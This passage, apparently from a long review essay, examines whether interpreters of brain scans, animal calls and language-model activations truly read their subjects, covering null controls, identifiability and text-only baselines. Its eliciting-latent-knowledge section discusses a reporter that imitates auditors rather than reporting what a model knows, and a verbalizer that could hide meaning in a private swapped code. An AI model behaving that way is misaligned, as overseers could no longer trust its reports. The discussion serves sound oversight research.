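- The family of candidates includes the mermaid's translator, and the prior never rates one of its translations as impossible.
- The family is restricted, for example to translators with a short description.
- The learner has unlimited computing power.

A small example shows how plausibility can be enough to single out one interpretation. Suppose the English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea", and the Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" matches "sharks" because each is the only word in its language that appears twice in one sentence. "Eog" must then mean "salmon" and "bennog" "herring".

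One of the paper's two models generalises this example. It treats each language as a network of concepts joined by relations, such as which animal eats which. With at least 99% probability, the error satisfies:

error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m) )

Here n is the number of English concepts, r the number of source concepts, and d the average number of relations per concept. The agreement between the two networks, α, runs from near 0 to 1, and O means "up to a constant factor". The second term shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate, but the first does not, because two parts of a network may have the same shape, and more recordings would not distinguish them. Matching a source concept to one of n English concepts takes about log n bits of information. Each relation the concept enters into can reveal a wrong match, if that relation tends to hold in both networks. A richer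 language with more in common with ours therefore leaves fewer ambiguities.

The other model assumes no structure in the source language, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Now α is the fraction of texts that are nonsense. A translator that gets a share ε of texts wrong has roughly an αε chance of producing nonsense on each text, and so avoids nonsense on m texts with probability of about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| candidates, the bad ones are likely to be gone once |Θ| × e^(−αεm) is small, which gives an error of about ln|Θ| / (αm). The full result is:

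error ≤ O( ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)) )

The new quantity, |T|, is the number of different texts in the source language. A simple language soon runs out of new texts that could reveal a wrong translator. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families of translators, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

This shows how the rest of a language can constrain the translation of a word, but it doesn't refute Quine, because the theory assumes that a correct translation exists, which he denied. A translator that always rendered "reef" as "ocean basin" would soon describe many sea turtles at the basin, to which a language model assigns a low probability. One that always rendered "rabbit" as "rabbit stage" would also score badly, but only because English speakers rarely mention rabbit stages. Quine knew that linguists favour familiar translations, but denied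 that this habit was evidence about the people being translated.

The paper concedes that translations could match the prior closely without being correct. Two beings might even converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### How well animal signals meet the assumptions

The theory starts with text, but a biologist starts with sound and must decide where each unit ends and which units count as the same. If software treats two sounds with different meanings as the same unit, as the neural networks in the toddler study sometimes did, a translator that gives each text only one translation will get at least one of them wrong.

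The network model also requires the meaning of a message to depend on its parts. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the communication systems of several animals are known to work this way, but a standalone alarm call has no parts to analyse. The nonsense model does not require this, but it still needs many distinct texts.

Small repertoires are the biggest obstacle. Suppose that each of the zebra finch's 11 or so call types stood for one concept and that the birds combined them in pairs. At 99% confidence, the network bound on the error rate, with its constants included, would then be above 100 whatever the other quantities are. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be uninformative. Even under the most favourable conditions, it guarantees an error rate below 10% only for systems with more than about 46,000 concepts. The bound is probably very loose, and accuracy did rise with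 the number of source concepts in small simulated networks. Finch calls may still be translatable, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Common ground is harder to assess. Whales and people both feed, raise young and avoid danger, which should raise α. But α measures agreement under the correct translation, so researchers cannot calculate it until they have that translation. The prior is similarly hard to assess, because a language model's estimates of what whales might plausibly communicate come from human writing. The method selects against the true translation if people would find it absurd, and breaks the tie arbitrarily if "leopard" and "climb" are equally plausible throughout.

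### Rival explanations of the same network

Even with full access to a network's internals, identifiability often fails, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people, and similar false findings occur in networks with random weights. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

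- Estimation error: the result varies with the data or random seed, or researchers ran many tests without correcting for the number.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers show, for example, that they can read a concept from the activations, but claim that the model uses it.

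Standard statistics addresses estimation error, and comparison with a suitable control network reveals many mismatches. Neither method can show which explanation is correct when two or more fit equally well, even if every measurement is perfect.

The paper makes this precise by treating an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions q about the network. Researchers choose a distribution μ over questions, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The average error is:

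L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer given by e) ], with q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. Adding questions can rule out explanations that previously fit perfectly, but it cannot restore rejected ones.

The data can fail to single out one interpretation for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where many explanations predict the recorded data equally well. This mainly affects methods such as probes (classifiers that read a concept from activations). The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that switch off parts of the network.

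A tiny network illustrates overdetermination. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests whether a set of units explains the output by setting the other units to 0. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest explanation makes the problem worse, because it rules out the complete explanation, A and B together, and leaves A tied with B. No impartial rule can choose between them, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

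Interventions can rule out more explanations. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves only the explanation that contains both.

The remedy for overdetermination is therefore more searching questions, usually asked through interventions. For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the permitted explanations, for example to simple ones. Horikawa's use of linear equations is such a restriction, and it is an assumption rather than a finding. The monkey example needs both remedies. Better observations may separate "leopard" from "climb", but only a restriction on acceptable translations excludes "leopard stage".

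In larger networks, backup mechanisms may operate only in certain contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence supports equally well. A single description from an NLA does not show how many such explanations there are. The paper argues that researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm need identifiability as much as anyone, because the evidence still has to single out that algorithm.

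### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a related problem that it called eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers train a reporter, a system that receives a model's internal state and answers questions about the model's knowledge. An activation oracle is a reporter in this sense.

Suppose a model can detect forged invoices that would fool any human auditor. Researchers train a reporter on thousands of easier invoices that auditors have labelled correctly. The resulting reporter might report whether the model has detected a forgery, or it might predict whether an auditor would think the invoice was forged. Both kinds of reporter give the same answer on every training example, so the data cannot distinguish them. They differ only on the forgeries that fool auditors, which are the reason for building a reporter.

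Harder examples help only if somebody knows the right answers, but a reporter could then imitate that better-informed person. Mislabelled examples make the problem worse. If auditors had passed some forgeries as genuine and the model had recognised them, the reporter that imitates auditors would score higher than the one that reads the model correctly.

Since the data underspecify the reporter, one response is to favour simpler reporters, but it is not clear whether imitating an auditor is simpler than reading the model. Imitation requires predicting human judgment, while reading the model requires translating its concepts into ours. The less its concepts resemble ours, the more complicated that translation is likely to be, and the more a preference for simplicity favours imitation.

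An NLA's main training uses no labelled answers, but it leaves the interpretation open in another way. If the verbalizer swapped "forged" and "genuine" in every description and the second model learned to swap them back, the two models would rebuild the activations just as well. Quine stated his thesis in a similar way, saying that all of a speaker's sentences could be rearranged without changing anything observable. Training the verbalizer first on ordinary English summaries makes such a code less likely, and Denamganaï looked for private conventions in one released NLA and found none.

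Denamganaï also points out that any experiment that labels an account of an activation as true or false either solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumes it is already solved. The paper suggests training NLAs to rank true accounts above closely matched false ones, but this would require true-or-false labels, which researchers don't have for claims about what a model suspects.

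## Controls that remove the signal

Researchers can test whether an interpreter depends on its subject without knowing the right answer to any question about that subject. In a null control, they remove the signal the interpreter should be reading, rerun the whole method, and check whether it still produces convincing accounts. This estimates how often a convincing account appears when it does not derive from the subject, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

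A control is only as informative as the choice of what to remove, because the interpreter can still use everything that remains.

| Control | What researchers take away | What the interpreter can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A dead animal, or a network with random weights | Any mental state or learned computation | Chance patterns, and information carried by the input |
| Scrambled brain data | The link between a scan and the picture the person saw | Typical pictures from training |
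| Noise in place of a recording | The whole signal | The generative prior, and any correct words supplied during the test |
| The text without the activations | Access to the model's internals | The text and the interpreter's own knowledge |
| Background sound without the call | The animal's voice | The place, the weather and the equipment |

### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analysis of the time picked out places in the fish's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situations.

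The error was statistical. An fMRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If there are 10,000 voxels and noise passes the test one time in 1,000, about ten voxels will appear active by chance in any brain, living or dead. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each voxel must pass a test that noise passes only five times in a million.

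The salmon study contributed to a wider re-examination of methods in neuroscience. Researchers later found that some widely used procedures produced more false positives than they should, and that teams given the same data and question reached different results.

### Networks with random weights

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It has learned nothing at that point, so any method that finds learned concepts in it is mistaken.

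*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small demonstration in which researchers gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They searched its activations for patterns that matched whether each review was positive or negative. Several patterns passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a probe trained on the activations predicted the sentiment with some success.

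A correction for the number of comparisons should remove the matching patterns, which were individually weak. Probes can be harder to control for, because their accuracy on a random network is sometimes far above chance. Even with random weights, a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn that difference from labelled examples. Its accuracy then comes from the text and the labels rather than from the network.

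Other methods fail in similar ways. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that some maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the classifier's weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. In 2025 Heap and colleagues found apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights.

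The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with chance. Researchers keep the architecture, randomise the weights, and apply the same method. They repeat this B times and count the random networks whose results are at least as strong as the trained network's. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

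Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 82% accuracy. Compared with random guessing at 50%, the network seems to add 32 percentage points. If probes on networks with random weights average 74%, training accounts for only 8 of those points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied such a test to probing, and some findings disappeared while the remaining effects became much smaller.

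The control can also be narrower. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained copy of the network can show when in training the result appears. None of these tests requires retraining the network under study. But the same paper calls this kind of correction a low bar. A probe that does better on the trained network than on random ones has found information that training put there, but the network may not use that information, and the problem of identifiability remains.

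Random weights are also a poor control for a verbalizer that has learned to read one particular model. Activations from a random network would be unlike anything in its training, so it might write nonsense about them only because they are unfamiliar. Its fluent accounts of the trained model could still come mostly from its prior.

### Pictures from scrambled brain data

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa and colleagues examined two systems that turn fMRI scans into pictures, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both work in the usual two stages, and some of the features they predict come from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common space. The systems' developers had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain samples from each of eight people.

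For the null control, the researchers shuffled each voxel's values across the pictures in the test set, one voxel at a time, so that no scan contained information about its own picture. They also copied a step from the original StableDiffusionReconstruction study, which had generated five images for each scan and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. With this step included, the scrambled scans still produced convincing pictures.

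The selection step uses the right answer, so the control had to include that step. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select images this way, and its developers later reported three images drawn at random from five.

Selecting among five images can succeed only if the system's outputs are already close to the targets. Shirakawa and colleagues traced this closeness to the dataset, whose pictures fell into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The training and test sets shared these groups, and many test pictures had near-duplicates in the training set.

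The mathematics of the decoder makes this overlap decisive. Both systems predict features with linear regression, and for any scan the prediction has the form:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures, and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the scan. The prediction is always a mixture of these features, so if they cluster around 40 themes, the output stays close to those themes whatever the brain is doing. The paper calls this problem output dimension collapse. The decoder might turn a scrambled scan into features close to "giraffe", and the generator would then draw a realistic giraffe. More flexible decoders can also collapse, and may be more prone to it.

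The team then tested whether the systems worked beyond their training data. In one test, the predicted CLIP features had to match the picture the person saw more closely than any of 8,859 training pictures, and they almost never did. Features from VGG19, an image-recognition network, passed the same test at a moderate rate. In another test, the team removed a whole group, such as skiing, from the training data, and the systems had to identify which of the 40 groups a skiing picture belonged to. Accuracy was often zero, below the 2.5% expected from guessing.

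On a second dataset, whose test pictures came from categories not used in training, both systems produced realistic but inaccurate images, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method called iCNN, which uses VGG19 features, gave faithful results on both datasets. Kamitani's laboratory had helped to develop iCNN, and the study analysed one participant from each dataset, so other groups need to repeat the comparison, although the shuffling result does not depend on it.

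The researchers also gave each generator the true features of the target picture instead of features decoded from brain activity, which shows the best result a perfect decoder could achieve. Even then, the two newer systems produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance, so better scans would not remove all of their error.

### How a failed decoder can score 75%

A common test measures how often a decoder's output is closer to the right picture than to one randomly chosen alternative. In the experiment that removed whole groups from training, scores on this test often stayed above 50%, even when the decoder could not identify the group at all.

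Shirakawa and colleagues explain how misleading the test can be with a simple formula. Suppose the test pictures fall evenly into k categories. The decoder cannot tell pictures in the same category apart, so it scores 50% on those pairs, and it succeeds with probability q on pairs from different categories. Its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories that it always tells apart, the decoder scores 75%. With 40 categories and a q of 0.9, it scores 89%, although it cannot distinguish between members of the same category, such as two giraffes.

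Circular scoring can also produce a high score, and it explains the 75% that Shirakawa and colleagues obtained when they reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima and colleagues. That study had reported reconstructing pictures that people had only imagined. Shirakawa's team rebuilt ten natural images using only the CLIP features decoded from the brain. The results looked quite unlike the targets and scored near chance on pixels. The 75% came from comparing CLIP features, but the method had adjusted each image until its CLIP features matched the decoded ones, so the score mainly showed that the adjustment had worked.

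The reanalysis also found that the original paper presented its results selectively. The main figures showed the participant with the best results. When the reanalysis team ran the published code several times on the same data, they got noticeably different pictures and could not consistently match the quality of the showcased examples.

Brain decoding in general can avoid these faults, which are specific to particular systems and datasets. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues found that a linear decoder could identify a new group once its training data covered enough different groups, but adding more examples of the same few groups did not help. The number of groups needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the feature space. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite later work by Otsuka and colleagues in which a sparse decoder, which restricts the inputs used for each feature,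 recovered new kinds of image from small datasets.

### Sentences from noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheaper and safer than implanting electrodes in the brain, so a system that turned EEG into sentences could help many people who cannot speak. Several studies had reported good scores on this task. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the EEG with random numbers.

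They used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An encoder converts the EEG for each word into a form that a pretrained language model can use to write the sentence. They trained three language models (BART, Pegasus and T5) on either EEG or noise and tested them on either EEG or noise, which gave four combinations for each model.

Training and testing on noise shows what score is possible without any brain data. Training on EEG and testing on noise shows whether a finished decoder depends on its input. Researchers need both tests, since a decoder might ignore the EEG only because its developers trained it badly.

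The team also varied teacher forcing, which replaces each word the model has written with the correct one before the model predicts the next. This is a normal way to train a model, but in a test it gives the model most of the answer, and nobody could do it for a patient whose sentence is unknown.

The table gives results for one of the two ZuCo task combinations. The score is BLEU-1, which reflects how many of the output's words also occur in the correct sentence.

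| Language model | Teacher forcing in the test | EEG throughout | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART | No | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Teacher forcing roughly tripled the scores, and brain data made almost no difference. When T5 had to rely on its own words, it scored about one point higher with EEG on one combination of tasks and half a point higher on the other. Without teacher forcing, the decoders often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a lukewarm film review, the decoder trained on EEG described someone's election to the US House of Representatives, and the one trained on noise described someone's education at the University of Virginia.

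Other researchers have since adopted the control. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), which uses magnetic recordings of brain activity, matches its noise to the scale and variance of the real data. According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues later recommended testing without teacher forcing, comparing results with noise, and reporting confidence intervals. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) takes as its baseline shuffled EEG, which resembles real recordings more closely than random numbers do.

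The problem persists. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) describes an earlier decoder, GLIM, that still writes fluent sentences beginning "He was" when given pure noise. The paper's new system instead writes gibberish containing almost none of the correct content words. This failure is better because a user can see that something is wrong. But noise looks very different from EEG, so a decoder could produce gibberish from noise and still be unable to read a single word from a real brain.

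### A dataset designed to pass

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave the most direct reply to Jo and colleagues in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*. They tested eight models on ZuCo and confirmed that EEG and noise gave statistically indistinguishable scores, but they blame the dataset. A person's EEG for the same sentence changes from day to day, and ZuCo lacks the repeated readings that would let a decoder learn what stays constant.

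For the team's own dataset, COFETT, two participants read short Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them, over eight days. Each sentence appeared either 4 or 16 times. The team also changed the score to measure how well features predicted from the EEG correlate with features of the correct sentence, so the decoder doesn't have to generate text. The best model, EEGPT, scored 0.17 with EEG and 0.07 with noise, and the other seven models also scored higher with EEG than with noise.

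This looks like a passed control, but the COFETT comparison may rest on noise results carried over from ZuCo. For all eight models, the percentage scores listed for noise are identical on the two datasets to two decimal places. The datasets contain different sentences in different languages, so separate tests would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

The written output did not improve either. On the new data, the BART-based decoder scored 14.4 on BLEU-1 with EEG and 14.2 with noise. Any information the features contained did not reach the decoded sentences, which are what a patient would need.

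Zhang and colleagues also compared the recordings directly. When the same person was recorded at close times, one measure of similarity averaged 21.7% for the same sentence and 21.5% for different sentences. Similarity was three to four points lower when the recordings came from different days, so the date affected it far more than the sentence did. Between different people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less similar than recordings of different sentences.

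In another experiment, the team trained and tested on different repetitions of the same sentences. Training on more repetitions or more of the tested sentences helped, but adding sentences from outside the test set did not. A decoder that only identifies which of its training sentences someone is recalling would do better than noise but could not decode a new sentence. It might help a patient choose from a fixed list of requests, but that is much less than turning thoughts into text.

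### Interpreters that see only the text

For language models, the most useful control often removes the activations and keeps the text. Information is privileged if someone can get it from a model's internals but not by reading the text or prompting the model. A verbalizer that only repeats what the text implies provides no privileged information, even if it is accurate.

Li and colleagues tested this with two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama3 and Ministral. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations.

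| Average accuracy | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning (all activations) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (one activation) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A tie means that these questions cannot show whether the verbalizers used the activations, because a model that knows the currency of Japan needs only the word "Japan" to answer. The team also showed that activations contain enough information for a verbalizer to answer this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama3's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama3. On four of the six sets of questions, that copy's answers were at least as accurate as those from Latent Interpretation Tuning.

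To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers gave the subject facts that the verbalizer did not have. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the subject on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

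Latent Interpretation Tuning named the right country 72% of the time in the first version and 3% in the second. In the third, both verbalizers scored zero on every attribute, although the team confirmed that the subject had learned the facts. When the verbalizers read activations from the subject trained on shuffled facts, their output matched the original stereotyped answers better than the shuffled ones. Their output reflected their own associations with a name rather than what the subject had learned about the person.

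The researchers then reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer on facts about invented people whom the subject had never encountered. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but Latent Interpretation Tuning gave answers that matched the invented facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible values, so lucky guesses probably account for part of this, but even the guesses reflected the verbalizer's own training.

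These experiments used small models and older verbalizers, so they do not show that every verbalizer fails to read facts from its subject, but researchers can apply the same control to newer ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes several tests with a similar purpose. In one, an oracle must predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning, which the text so far may not reveal. Another checks for invented details about the reasoning, and a third checks for statements too vague to be wrong.

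A verbalizer can also pass one control and do poorly on a closely related one. Denamganaï tested an NLA whose accounts easily beat accounts of other activations but only narrowly beat edited versions containing one false claim. That narrow advantage disappeared when the edits changed an account's wording without changing any checkable claim. This suggests that the advantage reflected truth, though the effect was modest and the margins of error overlapped.

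### Predicting what an edit will do

Questions about currencies are far from the uses people have in mind for verbalizers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the text-only control to the more practical problem of predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was asked to explain a computer program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the error, and anyone who understood this could have predicted that changing them would make it less frequent.

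An AI agent found thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Each edit yielded a claim that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because the agent had chosen to test each of them.

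A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could not try the edit or alter the activations, since that would have given it the answer.

None of the three tools improved predictions over using the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the predicting agent and found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's instructions and settings overnight, without success.

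The tools' output changed the predicting agent's estimates and sometimes improved them, for example by revealing an association that the model had memorised. In other cases the output left out the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled the gains. The accounts usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely a causal link between them. The NLA's accounts contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

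This is strong evidence about what current tools add for a capable reader, but weaker evidence about what activations contain. The predicting agents were far more capable than the models they studied, so they could often work out from the transcript what a tool might have shown them. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. The result might differ with a weaker reader or a behaviour that leaves fewer clues in the text.

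A negative result can also come from a badly worded question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a positive control in which an activation oracle had to report an answer that the model had already begun to state. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" With the same activations, it was right in 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when asked to choose between the two possible answers, "walk" and "drive". Even 11 is unimpressive, since random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in ten. But because the scores varied so much with the wording, researchers need to test an oracle on a case where the answer is certainly present before they conclude that it found nothing.

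The opposite mistake is to credit a tool with a gain that comes from asking the model better questions. *Pando* (2026) recommends giving the text-only baseline the same examples and budget as the tools, and separating models that explain themselves faithfully from those that give misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were faithful, prompting alone matched or beat every method that looked inside the model. The tools are therefore most likely to help when the model's explanation is missing or false, and a benchmark containing only models with faithful explanations would understate their value.

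Verbalizers have kept improving. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published three months after the study by Karvonen and colleagues, describes NLAs that draw on several layers and positions and make fewer false claims. It also reports that longer training improves some abilities while others level off or decline. An account with fewer false claims is more reliable but not necessarily privileged, because a summary of the transcript could also be entirely accurate.

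### Background sound in animal recordings

The best-known example of an unnoticed cue in animal research is Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. As Kamitani and Shirakawa recount, Hans was responding to bodily cues that the questioner gave without realising it. Pfungst's control removed those cues without changing the arithmetic.

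Classifiers of animal calls have an equivalent problem with background sound. A recording of a call also contains wind, insects, other animals, echoes and equipment hum. If a bird always sings from the same territory, a classifier may identify it by the background sounds of that place rather than by its call.

In a 2019 study, Dan Stowell and colleagues examined whether their system for identifying individual little owls, chiffchaffs and tree pipits by sound was relying on background noise. As a control, they tested it on stretches of recording in which the bird was silent, and found evidence that the background could reveal a bird's identity. They also mixed one bird's song with the background from another's territory. A system that relies on the background should then name the other bird instead of the singer. Adding mixed recordings to the training data reduced the problem, because the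 background no longer predicted the answer.

The same checks apply to classifiers of emotion or meaning. If researchers record contented pigs on one farm and distressed pigs on another, a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by the sound of the ventilation. Running the classifier on the pauses between calls would reveal this. If the pauses alone predict the emotion as well as the calls do, the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it has detected emotion in the pigs' voices.

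Removing the call does not rule out cues in the voice itself. Each animal has its own voice, so if the frightened calls come mostly from a few individuals, a classifier can learn to recognise those animals. Researchers usually set aside a random tenth of the calls for testing, which leaves the same animals in both the training and test sets. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore advise researchers to state the level at which they ran a control. Holding out whole individuals or recording sessions is a harder test than holding out random calls, and testing on a new population or setting is harder still.

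A classifier that passes all of these tests is using something in the call that carries over to new animals and places. A classifier meant to tell pleasant from unpleasant emotion could still be detecting arousal, if the unpleasant situations were also the more exciting ones. Tests with background recordings and new individuals cannot rule this out, because arousal and unpleasantness would still occur together. Researchers would need to record calls in pleasant and unpleasant situations that excite the animals equally, and use an independent measure, such as heart rate, to check that they do.

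## Tests on people and animals whose state is known another way

Controls can show that an interpreter's accounts depend on the subject, but not that they are correct. To measure accuracy, researchers test the interpreter on subjects whose state they can establish another way, such as volunteers who can say what they heard. They then use it on subjects who cannot confirm its accounts.

From the first group, an interpreter learns p(s | x), the probability of each state s given a recording x. Its accuracy carries over to the second group if the two groups' recordings are similar and p(s | x) is the same in both. Researchers can compare the recordings, but they cannot directly check whether p(s | x) has changed, because they would have to know s in the second group, and then they would not need the interpreter. After a stroke, for example, a different part of the brain may take over some language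 functions, so a patient's scan could look ordinary and still mean something different from the same scan in a healthy volunteer.

| Tested on | How researchers know the answer | Wanted for |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people listening to stories | The transcript of the story | People who cannot speak |
| Volunteers recalling a memorised picture | The picture | Free imagination |
| Volunteers told to imagine playing tennis | The instruction, and the volunteers' word that they followed it | Unresponsive patients |
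| Animals calling in familiar situations | Human judgement of the situation | Animals in unfamiliar situations, and other species |

### Speech that people hear or imagine

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published an influential decoder that turns brain scans into continuous language. Three people each spent 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories. The team used these scans to build a model of each person's brain that predicts its response to a given string of words. To decode a new scan, the decoder uses a language model to generate possible continuations of the text so far. The brain model predicts the scan that each continuation would have produced, and the decoder keeps the ones whose predictions best match the actual scan.

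The team tested the decoder on a story that the participants had not heard during training. The output matched the transcript poorly word for word, with error rates of 92% to 94%, compared with about 96% for text that the language model generated without brain data. It did better on a measure of meaning, where the decoded text was closer to the story than chance would explain at 72% to 82% of time points, depending on the participant. When the narrator said that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started to learn to drive. It captured the gist but changed "I" to "she", an error that could matter a great deal to a patient making a request.

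The participants also imagined telling five one-minute stories and later told them aloud outside the scanner for transcription. The decoded text matched the correct one of the five transcripts every time, whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time. This shows that the decoder can pick up imagined speech, although distinguishing between five rehearsed stories is much easier than transcribing one.

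Decoding required cooperation and became much worse when participants silently named animals or told themselves another story while they listened. A decoder trained on one person also did barely better than chance on another, which is a serious obstacle for someone with aphasia who cannot follow the 16 hours of stories used for training. In 2025 Tang and Huth reported a partial solution, adapting a decoder trained on other people to a new person with about 70 minutes of scans. They could record these scans while the person watched silent films. They tested the method on healthy people and only simulated the effects of brain damage, so any estimate of its accuracy in aphasia is an extrapolation.

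Implanted electrodes allow researchers to test some of the people they hope to help. Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues (2025) worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. When participants imagined saying a sentence the researchers gave them, a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got 26% to 54% of the words wrong. These participants could still communicate, so they could confirm that they had followed the instruction.

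An assigned sentence is different from a private thought, so the team also asked participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to use inner speech. The researchers detected traces of number words as the participants counted. They could check these against the display, even though nobody had told the participants which words to think. When the researchers asked open questions, the decoded text mostly made no sense. The good scores therefore apply to deliberate, cued inner speech, and give little reason to trust a transcript of someone's unprompted thoughts.

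Caption accuracy shows a similar but smaller decline for remembered scenes. Horikawa's method picked the right clip out of 100 about half the time when people were watching it, but nearly 40% of the time for the best participants when they were only recalling it.

### From seen pictures to imagined ones

A person who watches a clip and a person who remembers it may both be healthy volunteers, or even the same volunteer. What changes is the state, and with it the ground truth, since researchers have only a stand-in for an imagined picture. Zhang and colleagues sort imagery experiments by where the imagined content comes from, which determines how good the stand-in can be:

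- In maintenance, the person sees a picture during the trial and holds it in mind after it disappears.
- In recall, the person memorises a picture before the session and brings it back to mind on a cue.
- In generation, the person imagines something from a word or description, with no picture to copy.

In the reviewed studies, researchers scored reconstructions against an image only when people were recalling a known photograph. No study built a target for scoring content that people made up, so the published scores don't cover someone asked to imagine a lighthouse, still less someone whose mind is wandering.

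Asking people to keep in mind a picture they have just seen provides a reliable target, but a decoder could succeed by detecting what remains of their response to seeing it. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, the target picture appears within every imagery trial, so Zhang and colleagues treat imagery and short-term memory as mixed together in that data.

The decoders that they compared on imagined pictures had all learned from seen ones. One way to do this is to learn a function g that predicts the brain's response to any picture, and then to search for the picture s that best explains the scan x:

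decoded picture = the s that maximises p(x | g(s)) × p(s)

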